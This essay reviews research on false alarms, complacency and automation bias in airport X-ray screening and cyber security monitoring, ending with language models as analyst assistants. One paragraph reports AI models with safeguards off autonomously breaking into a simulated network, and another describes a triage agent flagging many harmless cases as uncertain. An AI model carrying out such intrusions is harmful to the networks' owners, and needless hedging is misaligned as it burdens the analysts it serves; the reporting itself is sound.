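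People who have experienced many false alarms respond slowly to later alarms or ignore them, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. They usually measure it by compliance, the extent to which an operator acts on alerts. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) argue in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* that compliance depends on the PPV because that is the property operators can learn from experience. Operators find out how often alerts turn out to be correct, but they cannot easily observe the false alarm rate, which also depends on all the harmless cases that raised no alert.

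Someone who cannot check an alarm will be right most often by responding to every alarm if most are correct and to none if most are false. Earlier experiments found that few people do this. Most responded to roughly the same share of alarms as were correct, a habit known as probability matching. If 80% of alarms are correct, a person who responds to a random 80% of them is right only 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), compared with 80% for a person who responds to all of them.

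Manzey and colleagues ran four experiments with a total of 256 participants, who did a quality control task with the help of an alarm system while working on other tasks. The researchers set the PPV at five levels between 0.1 and 0.9 by changing how often faults occurred. In the first experiment, participants could not check whether an alarm was correct, and most left many alarms unanswered when the PPV was 0.5 or lower. In the second, they could check the underlying data, though this took time away from another task, and they left far fewer alarms unanswered. This benefit remained when checking took more effort, but it depended on how much other work participants had to do.

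These results suggest that low PPVs are most harmful where operators cannot check alerts or are too busy to do so. The cry-wolf effect should therefore be small at a checkpoint, where a screener can always look at the X-ray image, but only if the image allows the screener to tell a correct alert from a false one.

### An experiment with 122 screeners

David Huegli and colleagues at CASRA tested this in 2020 at a simulated checkpoint, where 122 professional screeners looked for guns, knives, complete bombs and bare explosives. A bare explosive has no detonator, trigger or power source, and often looks like a harmless lump of organic material on an X-ray. The detector highlighted possible explosives, and the screeners decided which bags to send for a search.

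The researchers compared three detector setups, which CASRA's *Science & Security* (2021) describes in detail. The first resembled the equipment then in use at airports. The second had a lower hit rate but far fewer false alarms. The third used the standard detector on only a quarter of bags, as if the airport had selected them by the risk of the passenger and the flight.

| Detector | Hit rate | False alarm rate | PPV in the experiment | Alerts that screeners acted on | PPV if 1% of bags held explosives |
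|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 86% | 20% | 0.3 | 28% | 0.04 |
| Few false alarms | 60% | 5% | 0.5 | 48% | 0.11 |
| Active for a quarter of bags | 21% | 5% | 0.3 | 32% | 0.04 |

With the standard detector, screeners ignored about half of the correct alerts on bare explosives. They would have detected more by sending every marked bag for a search. Complete bombs were easier to detect because screeners could recognise them without an alert. They detected 79–88% of these bombs, even with the detector that marked only about a fifth of them.

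The share of alerts that screeners acted on was close to the share that were correct, which looks like probability matching. But their choices were not random, since they acted on correct alerts more often than on false ones. The match is also weaker evidence of distrust than it seems, because a perfect screener, who upheld every correct alert and cancelled every false one, would have acted on exactly 30% of alerts when the PPV was 0.3.

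The ignored alerts on bare explosives are better evidence of a cry-wolf effect, which is how CASRA interprets them. But a screener who trusted the detector reasonably well might still cancel an alert after seeing what looked like a block of cheese in the marked area. The experiment probably shows both distrust and the difficulty of recognising explosives, in unknown proportions.

The screeners' scepticism had a benefit, because they cancelled most of the false alerts. As a result, the standard detector led to about as many unnecessary searches as the other two, although it raised four times as many false alarms.

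The 0.3 in the table flatters the standard detector, because explosives were much more common in the experiment than at an airport. Rearranging the odds formula gives the prevalence that the figures imply:

p / (1 − p) = (f / h) × PPV / (1 − PPV) = (0.20 / 0.86) × (0.3 / 0.7) ≈ 0.10,

so p is about 9%. The same calculation for the detector with few false alarms gives about 8%, and the difference is small enough to come from rounding in the published PPVs. Roughly one bag in 12 therefore contained explosives. At real checkpoints the share is 1–2%, according to CASRA, and nearly all of those are projected images or simulated explosives in covert tests. At that prevalence, the standard detector's PPV would be between 0.04 and 0.08. If only one bag in 10,000 contained explosives, it would be about 0.0004, or one correct alert in 2,300.

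If compliance continues to fall with the PPV, airport screeners would ignore correct alerts even more often than those in the simulation did. That trend can't be used to predict an exact figure, because screeners at work know that tests are frequent and that a miss goes on their record. Detectors have also improved, but even with an 85% hit rate and a 5% false alarm rate, the PPV at 1% prevalence is only about 0.15.

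A later experiment had more favourable results. In CASRA's *Science & Security* (2025), screeners detected more than 90% of complete bombs in every condition, although the detector made more errors in some conditions than in others. Their false alarm rates and ratings of trust in the detector did not differ significantly between conditions. A detector's mistakes therefore do not always damage screeners' work. However, screeners had already recognised complete bombs well without help in 2020, so this result does not remove the concern about bare explosives.

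### When ignoring an alert is reasonable

A low PPV does not by itself justify ignoring alerts. Let q be the probability that an alert is correct, C the cost of an unnecessary search and L the loss from a missed threat. A search is worthwhile if the expected loss it prevents exceeds the expected waste:

qL > (1 − q)C, or q / (1 − q) > C / L.

In the example with 5,000 false alerts, the odds that an alert is correct are 1 to 555. Searching every marked bag is worthwhile if missing a threat is more than 555 times as bad as making an unnecessary search. At three minutes per search, each threat found takes about 28 hours of work. Most people would accept that much work to keep a bomb off an aircraft, but few shop managers would send a guard out 555 times to catch one shoplifter. A shop guard who ignored such alerts would be acting sensibly.

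CASRA recommends that when the PPV is below 0.5, airports should have screeners send every bag with an alert for a search, or refer those bags automatically. Computer simulations suggest that a checkpoint could search 5% of bags this way without extra staff, but that searching 20% would be impractical. The advice is sound for explosives, but the 0.5 threshold makes little difference because every detector in the table has a PPV below 0.5 at real prevalence. Under the rule, screeners at any checkpoint using one of these detectors would no longer decide which bags with alerts to search. Whether they should keep that decision depends on the burden of searches and the harm from misses, which the PPV does not measure.

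An operator can also examine the evidence before deciding. Suppose a screener upholds 80% of correct alerts and cancels 75% of false ones. With 9 correct and 5,000 false alerts, the screener saves 3,750 searches and misses an average of 1.8 threats, or one threat for about every 2,100 searches saved. Cancelling alerts is reasonable if that ratio is acceptable. A better image or a more skilled screener improves the ratio, but cancelling without looking does not, because it discards correct and false alerts at the same rate.

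The officers at Y-12 had two pieces of evidence of a break-in, an alarm and hammering on the wall of a uranium store. Each was weak on its own, because hammering had a familiar harmless explanation and the site had hundreds of false alarms a month. Together they were considerably stronger, because an innocent explanation had to cover both, but nobody seems to have considered them jointly.

Organisations sometimes respond to such failures by adding more alarms, which Dillon and colleagues warn has drawbacks of its own. In the example, an organisation could add a second detector that is just as good and whose errors are independent of the first one's. If an alert from either detector were enough to mark a bag, the pair would detect 99% of threats, but false alerts would nearly double to about 9,750 and the PPV would drop to 0.10%. If both detectors had to agree, false alerts would fall to about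 250 and the PPV would rise to 3%, but the pair would miss about two of the ten threats instead of one.

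## Trusting the machine when it is wrong or silent

The officers at Y-12 dismissed a correct alarm. Operators can also make the opposite mistake and depend on a detector so heavily that nobody catches its errors. The amount of harm depends on what the detector got wrong.

### One bag and three errors

At a checkpoint where the detector marks only explosives, it puts a red frame around a block of cheese in a harmless rucksack. The screener sends the bag for a search without looking closely. A colleague opens it and finds the cheese, and the passenger loses three minutes. The same error does more harm in a cyber security centre, where the response may be to disconnect a computer that people need.

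Suppose the laptop contains a bomb, but the detector's score falls just short of the threshold and no frame appears. The screener has watched the detector mark such laptops many times in tests, so an image without a frame looks safe. The screener glances at it and presses "OK", and nobody searches the bag.

In the last version the laptop is harmless, but a knife stands on edge beside it. The detector again marks the cheese. The screener examines the frame, recognises the cheese, cancels the alert and clears the bag with the knife inside. Researchers call an alert a miscue when it marks a harmless object while the real threat is elsewhere in the image. The screener judged the alert correctly but treated that as enough to clear the whole bag. A screener who believed the alert might have done better, because a colleague searching the bag for the supposed explosive could have found the knife.

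Psychologists have two terms for relying too much on a machine. Complacency means checking an automated system too little because it usually works, as the screener did with the unmarked laptop. Automation bias means following a machine's advice when available evidence shows it is wrong, as the screener did by sending the cheese for a search. Some researchers also use "automation bias" for missing a threat because no alert appeared, so the terms overlap.

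### How attention moves away from the machine

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, treats both problems as matters of attention. It concludes that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one. A guard who has to answer the radio and log a delivery must take time from another task, and the camera feed that software is already monitoring is an obvious choice.

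The best-known evidence is *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993). Forty people used a flight simulator for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored for malfunctions, and they had to notice any it missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant, either high or low, for some participants and alternated between high and low every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant routine were substantially worse than the others at noticing its failures. This difference disappeared when monitoring was the only task.

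A plausible explanation is that operators learn to skip checks. Each time they skip one and nothing goes wrong, skipping seems a little safer, and they save time immediately. A system whose reliability changes every ten minutes keeps interrupting this learning. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* describes a computer simulation that reproduces both the effect of varying reliability and the benefit of occasionally returning control to the operator.

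Checking less is not always a mistake, because a good detector's silence is real evidence. If D is the detector's hit rate, f its false alarm rate and p the prevalence of threats, then

odds of a threat after silence = (1 − D) / (1 − f) × p / (1 − p).

In the earlier example of 100,000 bags, the detector with a 90% hit rate and a 5% false alarm rate leaves about 95,000 bags unmarked, one of which contains a bomb. Checking them all at four seconds per image would take screeners about 106 hours. They would sometimes miss the bomb, so the average time per bomb found would be longer. Whether this checking is worthwhile depends on the harm a bomb would do and on whether screeners must inspect the bags for weapons anyway. Complacency means checking less than the stakes justify, so it is harder to demonstrate than a drop in checking.

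The formula also connects complacency with the low-prevalence effect. In this example, bombs are nearly ten times rarer among unmarked bags than among all bags. Even a screener who ignored the detector's reputation would find fewer threats among the unmarked bags and become more willing to answer "OK".

### How often people follow wrong advice

Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists an AI system's ratings of 40 mammograms, 12 of which were deliberately wrong. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) reports that inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of cases correctly when the advice was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Part of each gap reflects the help that correct advice gave, but wrong advice plainly misled even very experienced readers.

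An experiment with pictures of aircraft found a much smaller effect. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received a suggestion from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. The public switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 9% of the easier trials, and the cadets in 3.9%.

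Those percentages probably understate the influence of wrong advice. The number of trials they are based on matches the total number of easier trials with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right or agreed with the participant. When wrong advice contradicted their own answer, participants must have switched more than 9% of the time.

Kahn and colleagues think that military education and familiarity with AI may explain the cadets' advantage, but skill at the task explains it at least as well. In practice rounds, cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly and the public only 52%, which is barely better than guessing. People who cannot tell the aircraft apart have little reason to prefer their own answer. Cadets changed their answers about as often with an AI adviser (6.5% of trials) as with a human one (6.1%). Describing the adviser as thoroughly tested had a larger effect,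 raising their switching rate from 4.6% to 8.5%. Some of what researchers call automation bias may be a general readiness to take advice.

Whether a study finds automation bias also depends on who takes part. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited online workers to make judgements in which they had no stake or knowledge, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies of experts doing their own kind of work found much weaker evidence of bias or none. The radiologists are an exception, so it would be unwise to assume that professional screeners are safe from automation bias.

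Effort also seems to affect whether people correct a machine. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed labels suggested by an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong label when the correction took extra work, or when they had a favourable view of AI. Similarly, a screener can agree that an unmarked bag is safe with one click, but in many systems has to find and mark the suspect object to reject the bag.

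Evidence is mixed on whether busy people depend more on machines. The flight simulator experiment supports this for monitoring. For judging explicit advice, *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* cites research in which automation bias appeared even without a second task and grew as the advice became more complicated to verify. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested time pressure directly on medical experts estimating the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images. In 560 assessments with AI support, experts abandoned a correct judgement after wrong advice 38 times (about 7%) and corrected a wrong judgement after right advice 29 times. Time pressure did not change how often wrong advice overturned a correct judgement, but it was associated with larger errors when experts followed wrong advice. The researchers had too few cases to test that difference.

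### Miscues in 534 bags

Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, studied the problem at an airport. They tested 112 professional screeners and analysed the results of 99, excluding seven with unusually low detection and six who had not finished. Each screener practised on 66 images with feedback and then inspected 534 without it, with a ten-minute break halfway. The colour images showed each bag from two angles. Screeners had the usual 15 seconds per image and had to click on the suspicious object before rejecting a bag.

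Of the 534 bags, 64 contained a complete bomb, 32 a gun and 32 a knife. A simulated explosives detector marked 48 of the bombs and raised 32 false alarms, for a hit rate of 75% and a false alarm rate of 7%. Both rates are realistic for machines in use. The researchers randomly assigned screeners to three groups, which differed only in where the false alarms appeared.

| | False alarms only | Miscues only | Both |
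|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong alerts on harmless bags | 32 | 0 | 16 |
| Wrong alerts on bags with a gun | 0 | 16 | 8 |
| Wrong alerts on bags with a knife | 0 | 16 | 8 |
| Marked bags that held any prohibited article | 60% | 100% | 80% |
| Bombs detected | 93% | 92% | 90% |
| Typical time to detect a bomb | 3.3 s | 3.4 s | 3.3 s |

In 2025 CASRA summarised favourable results for bombs and false alarms, apparently from this experiment. The groups also did not differ significantly in the time they spent on harmless bags, and the share of bags that screeners wrongly rejected was no larger than the share the detector wrongly marked.

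Both groups that received miscues detected about eight percentage points fewer knives than the group with only ordinary false alarms. Guns are larger and easier to recognise, and only the group with both kinds of error detected significantly fewer of them. The detector was designed to look for explosives, not guns or knives, so its errors had impaired the search for threats it did not cover.

The eight-point drop is an average over all knives, but only half of the knife bags in the miscue group carried a miscue. If the other knives were unaffected, a miscue lowered the chance of detecting a knife by about 16 points. The same calculation for the group with both kinds of error, where only a quarter of the knife bags carried a miscue, gives about 32 points, which seems too large. Huegli and colleagues suggest that inconsistent errors are harder to adapt to. Screeners who saw only miscues could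 learn that a wrong alert meant a weapon elsewhere, and they were the least likely to accept wrong alerts. Chance differences between the groups may also have contributed, since each group had only about 33 people.

The scoring may exaggerate the danger, because a knife counted as detected only if the screener had clicked on it. A screener who rejected the bag because of the framed object scored a miss, although a colleague might have found the knife in a search. In other respects the experiment probably understates the danger. Nearly a quarter of the bags contained a threat, far more than at an airport, and in the miscue group every marked bag contained one. At a real checkpoint, a wrong alert gives a screener almost no information about whether the bag also contains a knife.

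The reason screeners missed the knives is uncertain. They may have stopped searching once they had dealt with the alert, much as people who find one target often overlook a second. But the groups did not differ in how long they spent on bags with guns or knives, which does not directly support this explanation. Eye tracking could show where they looked. CASRA's *Experiment on how APIDS affect image analysis* (2025) announced an eye-tracking study with airport officers and a detector that marks guns and knives, but no findings had appeared by then.

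In an older experiment by Goh, Wiegmann and Madhavan, students used a knife detector to help them search grey X-ray images, and they missed most of the knives when it marked the wrong place. The professionals did far better, perhaps because of their training and perhaps because colour makes objects easier to separate. Huegli and colleagues nevertheless recommend that airports search every bag with an explosives alert. That would solve the problem of miscues only if the search covered weapons too, because a swab for traces of explosive would clear a harmless item such as cheese but would not detect a knife in the same bag.

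The researchers also take their results as evidence against complacency, since screeners distinguished right alerts from wrong ones. The bomb results partly support this. Even if screeners upheld every correct alert, they must have found at least 60–72% of the 16 bombs that the detector missed, so they were not treating its silence as proof of safety. But no group worked without a detector, so the study can't rule out that screeners would have found more of those bombs unaided. The researchers also acknowledge that a detector whose alerts are wrong 40% of the time gives people little opportunity to become complacent.

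### False alerts that look like threats

A false alert around a pair of socks is easy to dismiss, but a pen seen end-on may look like a knife. *Some cues are more equal than others* (Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2020) tested whether plausible false alerts mislead people more. 120 psychology students inspected 256 grey X-ray images, half of which contained a gun or a knife. The detector's false alerts marked objects shaped somewhat like weapons for half the students, and objects that looked nothing like weapons for the other half. The researchers also varied whether the detector was correct on 72% or 91% of images, and whether students were told why it made mistakes.

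Students who saw plausible false alerts did worse at the task than the other group (d′ of 2.14 against 2.57) and agreed with more of the detector's alerts (79% against 70%). The paper's abstract gives these results the wrong way round. Only about one alert in five was false, so a nine-point gap across all alerts suggests that the groups differed much more in how often they agreed with the false ones.

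The published averages allow a rough reconstruction. The researchers measured response tendency by

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)],

where a negative value means that a person says "threat" readily. It was −0.21 with plausible false alerts and 0.18 with implausible ones. Combined with d′, these values imply that students with plausible false alerts detected about 90% of weapons and wrongly rejected about 19% of harmless bags. The other group detected about 87% and wrongly rejected about 7%. Plausible mistakes therefore led mainly to unnecessary searches, with no sign of more missed weapons.

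Explaining to students why the detector made mistakes did not improve detection. It slowed their responses to weapons from 1.37 to 1.59 seconds, perhaps because it made them more cautious. A short written warning therefore seems a weak remedy, though longer training with examples might work better.

This result suggests that improving detectors has a drawback. An improved detector stops marking socks before it stops marking knife-shaped pens, so its remaining false alerts are fewer but each is harder for a person to overrule. The difference could be larger at work than in the experiment, where the "plausible" objects only weakly resembled weapons. People in a pilot study rated their resemblance at 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 for the implausible objects.

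### Better detectors and the errors that remain

Better detectors may also make operators worse at finding the threats the detectors miss. As the hit rate rises, missed threats become rarer, so operators expect them less, get less practice finding them, and have fewer reasons to doubt the machine. The threats that a good detector still misses may also be difficult for people to find.

The system as a whole can still improve. With automatic referral, if a screener finds a share h of the threats the detector has missed, the share of all threats that gets through is

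(1 − D) × (1 − h).

At the values used earlier, 75% for D and 50% for h, 12.5% of threats get through. If the detector improves to 80%, the screener must still find at least 37.5% of the remaining threats for the checkpoint to be as safe as before. If it improves to 90%, the checkpoint is safer even if the screener finds none of the remaining threats, because at most 10% can get through. This calculation covers only the threats that the detector looks for. If a better explosives detector made screeners less careful about knives, they would miss more knives, and the detector would not catch them.

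The experiments give different results for how much operators' checking declines. In the students' baggage task, 72% of the poorer detector's "no target" messages were correct, compared with 91% of the better detector's. Students' acceptance of "no target" messages rose only from 77% to 85%, less than the improvement in performance justified. They also underestimated the better detector's accuracy by about 20 percentage points.

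Wiczorek and Meyer (2016), in *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications*, found that people distrusted messages that no target was present. Seventy-two students saw a blurred image for one second, together with a message about whether it contained a target. They could then give up two points to look again before answering, with ten points at stake. They looked again more often after being told there was no target than after being told there was one, even when both kinds of message were equally reliable. The difference was greater when the researchers described the task as cancer screening than as sorting tissue.

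These results are evidence against the idea that people accept silence blindly, but they provide little evidence about airports. Half of the images in both experiments contained a target, and the reassuring messages in Wiczorek and Meyer's task were wrong 20–40% of the time. The explosives detector in the earlier example is wrong about one in every 95,000 bags it leaves unmarked. Complacency should be most likely when failures are that rare, and an experiment lasting an hour or two cannot reproduce that rarity.

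Researchers also disagree about how performance is affected by the amount of work the machine does, as distinct from how often it is right. According to the lumberjack model, which is based on a synthesis of many experiments, more automation improves ordinary performance but makes performance drop further when the automation fails. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the model with expert operators in a realistic simulator and did not find the predicted trade-off. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020), in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, replied that the study had not properly tested the model.

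Baggage screening also provides some evidence against the model. In *The Effect of Differing Degrees of Automation and Reliability*, Liechty (2019) had participants look for knives with one of two aids. One marked a location and left the decision to the participant, while the other displayed "pass" or "stop". The model predicts that the second aid should help more when it works well, because it automates more of the task. But the first helped more at 90% reliability, and neither helped at 60%. However, the 60% aids were unreliable from the start, so participants never had the long run of success that is supposed to make people stop checking.

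Operators' trust ratings are a limited guide to whether they check the machine. The airport experiment and the students' baggage task both found differences in behaviour between groups, but none in trust ratings. A classic experiment by Muir and Moray (1996) examined trust and operators' interventions in a simulated plant. FORRT's *Trust in automation. Part II*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, records one attempt to repeat it, in 2021, which produced inconsistent results. A manager who wants to know whether operators still check the machine should measure how many of its errors they catch.

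Newer detectors could change what screeners can infer from the absence of an alert. EU Global Threats' *AI-powered Weapons Detection in X-ray and CT Scanning Systems* (2026) finds that automated weapons detection is getting closer, but that a shortage of training data is slowing it and testing standards are unclear. Without agreed tests, screeners cannot know which weapons an unmarked image rules out. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) reports that AI models that can describe whole scenes omit hazards when given a narrow task, even though they could otherwise report them. A system asked to look for intruders might therefore fail to report smoke that it would have included in a general description. The paper predicts that people who trust the model will miss the omission, but it bases this prediction on earlier research on automation bias.

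A fair test of whether better detectors make operators less watchful would keep the missed threats the same and change only how well the detector performs on everything else. An airport upgrading its detector could do this by projecting the same stored threats into bags for several months before and after the change, always without a frame, while a second checkpoint kept the old detector for comparison. If screeners with the new detector still found as many of the unframed threats, that would be strong evidence against complacency at that airport. If they found fewer, the airport could compare the loss with the new detector's gains.

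## Alert overload in cyber security monitoring

The computers monitored by a cyber security operations centre keep producing alerts whether or not an analyst is free to read them. Analysts who fall behind cannot pause the alerts, the way airport screeners can stop the belt until they catch up. They therefore have to decide how much time each alert deserves, as well as whether it is correct.

### From log entry to closed case

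Roden's *An Empirical Study of Factors Impacting Cyber Security Analyst Performance* (2019) describes a common alert called "impossible travel". Someone signs in to an account from Seattle, and half an hour later someone signs in to it from New York. The sign-in service sends a record of both events to a central log system, which also collects records from firewalls and individual computers. A rule in that system compares the distance and time between the sign-ins and raises an alert. Other alerts come from signatures, which are patterns typical of a known attack, or from models that learn normal activity and flag departures from it.

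A junior analyst usually reviews each alert first. For an impossible travel alert, the analyst checks how many wrong passwords someone entered, whether the connections came from a phone network or a rented server, and whether the user was on a VPN, a service that can make a connection appear to come from another city. If a VPN explains the apparent travel, the analyst closes the case. If nothing does, the analyst passes it to a senior colleague, who checks what the account did next and compares it with other recent events. If the intrusion is real, the response might be to lock the account. Whoever closes the case writes a report.

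Roden worked as an analyst at a university whose monitoring system each day marked about 10,000 "notable behaviors" and raised about 100 alerts. Only two to four events a day were real incidents, so at most about 4% of the alerts could have been correct.

A correct alert can also go unanswered after it is escalated. In 2013, attackers stole card data from customers of the US retailer Target. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic recount in *99% False Positives* (2022) that a new $1.6 million detector had raised an alert about the attackers' software. Target's operations centre in Bangalore escalated it to the one in Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. Staff had also switched off a function that could have deleted the malicious file automatically.

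### What an analyst checks

Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, describe the routine at a large university's security centre, where two of the researchers joined as analysts during 14 months of fieldwork. For example, an alert might flag a campus device for contacting a suspicious internet address. The analyst looks up that address in several reputation services, searches the logs for the internal address that contacted it, finds out which device held the internal address at that moment, and traces the device to its owner. Each answer supplies the next search term, and every system has its own login and format. Analysts spent much of a shift copying values between browser tabs and only a small fraction of the time judging the evidence.

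These searches show what happened, but often not whether it is normal for the organisation. Alahmadi and colleagues collected examples in which a fact about the customer settled that question. One customer's network showed no activity on a Friday because its staff did not work that day. Another was sending a lot of data to an unfamiliar company that it had recently bought. A third sold a product whose name included the words "drop table", and each sale set off an alert because the same words are a database command for deleting data. The analysts could not switch off the rule that triggered these alerts because attackers use the command too.

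Analysts sometimes lack the knowledge they need. One team investigated a surge of strange traffic and eventually traced it to a security tool that colleagues had installed without telling anyone. Analysts at outsourced centres, which monitor other organisations' networks for a fee, see only the records each customer agrees to share. Some interviewees said that these analysts pass on doubtful alerts as a precaution, which moves part of the work to the customer.

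### What analysts mean by a false positive

The title of Alahmadi and colleagues' study comes from a lead analyst who said that 99% of the centre's alerts were false positives. The researchers surveyed 20 practitioners and then interviewed 21 in seven centres. In the survey, 14 agreed that their tools frequently raised false positives, yet respondents were evenly split on whether current intrusion detectors were inadequate.

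The interviews suggested an explanation. Analysts used "false positive" both for false alarms, where no security event had occurred, and for what one of them called benign triggers. Here the detector correctly finds what its rule describes, but the organisation has a legitimate reason for it. For example, a rule may flag outdated versions of the Java software platform in a company that knowingly runs hundreds of them. The interviewees attributed most of their false positives to benign triggers.

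Both kinds lower the positive predictive value and take up an analyst's time, but they need different remedies. A more accurate detector would raise fewer false alarms but would not reduce the Java alerts, because those detections are already correct. To reduce them, someone has to narrow the rule or give the system information about the organisation. A vendor's laboratory figure for false alarms is therefore a poor guide to how many useless alerts a particular customer will get.

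The study can't show how common each kind is, since it relied on what practitioners said, and most of the interviewees worked at British centres that the researchers reached through their own contacts. In its survey, 18 of 20 practitioners thought automated systems could not detect and assess threats without a human. Only two of the 20 used tools based on machine learning, so their opinion is weak evidence about the systems now on sale.

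### How many analysts a centre needs

The number of analysts a centre must have on duty is

alerts per day × minutes per alert / minutes each analyst has for alerts.

Suppose a hypothetical monitoring centre receives 600 alerts a day, each alert takes ten minutes to review, and each analyst spends six hours of an eight-hour shift reviewing them. One analyst can then review 36 alerts a day, so the centre needs 17 analysts each day. If it runs seven days a week and each analyst works five, it must employ about 24, before allowing for holidays and illness.

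With only 15 analysts on duty, the centre can review 540 alerts a day, and the backlog grows by 60 a day. After 30 days, 1,800 alerts are waiting. If analysts take them in order, a new alert waits more than three days. With 18 analysts on duty, the centre could review only 48 more alerts a day than arrive, so clearing the backlog would take more than five weeks.

Managers might never see this backlog. If the 15 analysts cut the average review from ten minutes to nine, they can handle all 600 alerts and the queue doesn't grow. The overload then leads to hastier decisions, which are much harder to count than waiting alerts. Some centres encourage haste by judging analysts on how many cases they close.

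Queues also form where there are enough analysts on average, because alerts arrive unevenly. In the simplest textbook model, with one analyst, random arrivals and widely varying review times, the average wait before a review begins is

u / (1 − u) × average review time,

where u is the share of the analyst's available time that alerts fill. With ten-minute reviews, the wait averages 40 minutes when u is 80%, 90 minutes when it is 90%, and more than three hours when it is 95%. A team with a shared queue has shorter waits, but they too rise steeply near full capacity. The 17 analysts in the example would be busy 98% of the time, so 17 is a bare minimum.

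Such delays matter more now that AI can run an intrusion. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models, with their safeguards off, broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network without human help in every completed run. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), though the test network had no active defenders and a setup error gave the model a head start.

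Published alert counts are a poor basis for this calculation. According to Vectra AI, which sells detection software, teams receive an average of 4,484 alerts a day and cannot deal with 67% of them (quoted in Conklin, Gao and North, 2026, *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*). Spending ten minutes on each alert in the remaining third would take about 247 hours a day, or the work of 41 analysts. Unless the teams are very large, analysts must be dealing with most of those alerts in seconds or in batches.

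In Alahmadi and colleagues' survey, 45% of practitioners received fewer than 5,000 alerts a day, but some in centres with fewer than 20 analysts reported more than 100,000. Even if 20 analysts all worked every day, each would have about four seconds per alert. Respondents probably counted alerts differently. Some may have included everything their tools produced, and others only what remained after software had combined related alerts.

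### The Cry Wolf experiment

Analysts with enough time may still judge alerts poorly if nearly all of them are false. Roden built a simulated alert system called Cry Wolf to test this effect, and analysed the results of 51 participants. Most were students with little relevant experience, and only two had worked in cyber security. Each participant decided whether to escalate each of 50 impossible-travel alerts. In one group 25 of the alerts were real, and in the other only two were. Roden calls these false alarm rates of 50% and 96%, meaning the share of alerts that were false.

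| | 25 of 50 alerts real | 2 of 50 alerts real |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 25 | 26 |
| Real alerts escalated | 84% | 98% |
| False alerts escalated | 32% | 26% |
| Escalated alerts that were real | 75% | 17% |
| Average time for the task | 14.0 min | 19.3 min |

The figure fell from 75% to 17% because real alerts were rarer, not because people judged them less accurately. If people who saw two real alerts had judged only as well as those who saw 25, about 10% of the alerts they escalated would have been real, rather than 17%.

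Roden suggests that a long run of harmless alerts teaches people what normal activity looks like, so that an attack stands out. The 98% is weak support for this idea because it rests on two real alerts per person, one of which Roden had designed to be obvious. The other group also had to judge many real alerts that were less obvious. Roden also describes an experiment by Sawyer and Hancock that suggests the opposite. Thirty people each checked 300 emails for attacks, and they detected a smaller share when 1% of the emails were malicious than when 20% were. That result agrees with the low-prevalence effect in baggage screening.

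The difference in time is hard to interpret too. Roden accidentally put a whole class of 20 students in the group with 25 real alerts. Most of the people who had volunteered outside class ended up in the other group, and they worked more slowly, perhaps because they were more conscientious.

Participants did not ignore alerts as the cry-wolf effect predicts, perhaps because escalating had no downside for them. One wrote that they escalated doubtful cases so that no threat would go unnoticed. In a real centre, at the rates in the right-hand column, if 40 of 1,000 alerts were real, a senior analyst would have to read 39 real cases and about 250 false ones.

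### Language models as assistants

Security operations centres already use software to filter and rank alerts and to group related ones. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of research on alert screening, treats language models as a further stage, meant to reduce the demands on analysts' attention. It finds that rigorous evidence on the models' costs and benefits is still limited.

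*LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) is the longest study of analysts' own use of language models. It covers 3,090 questions that 45 analysts at the security company eSentire asked OpenAI's GPT-4 over ten months from May 2023. In 31% of the questions, analysts wanted help with computer commands, typically to find out what a command in the logs would do. In another 22%, they asked the model to write or improve text, such as an incident description, and 11% were about program code. Use grew from fewer than ten questions a day to more than 30, but it varied widely between analysts. One asked about 600 questions, while 34 of the 45 were light users.

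Singh and colleagues conclude that analysts used the model to make sense of evidence but made the decisions themselves. Any other result was unlikely, because the model had no access to the centre's systems and company rules barred analysts from giving it confidential data, so it could rarely have had enough information to judge an alert. The researchers did not measure whether the model made analysts faster or more accurate. CSIRO's *AI cybersecurity study*, a summary from the Australian research agency behind the project, announces a follow-up with two years of data.

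Banstola and colleagues built an agent, a language model that can run searches and use the results to choose the next search. It carried out the series of lookups described earlier and drafted a report with a verdict and a recommendation. It could read records but could not close a case, lock an account or change anything else. Six experienced analysts used it on 108 real cases between April and July 2026.

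The analysts kept some or all of the agent's text in 91% of cases but agreed with its verdict in only 67%. Most of the disagreement came from the agent's caution. It labelled 40 cases uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of them as harmless. Fifteen of those 26 alerts concerned a tunnel, which lets people reach a device from the internet. An intruder might set one up, but university students often do so for their own projects. The analysts knew this, but it wasn't recorded in any system the agent could search.

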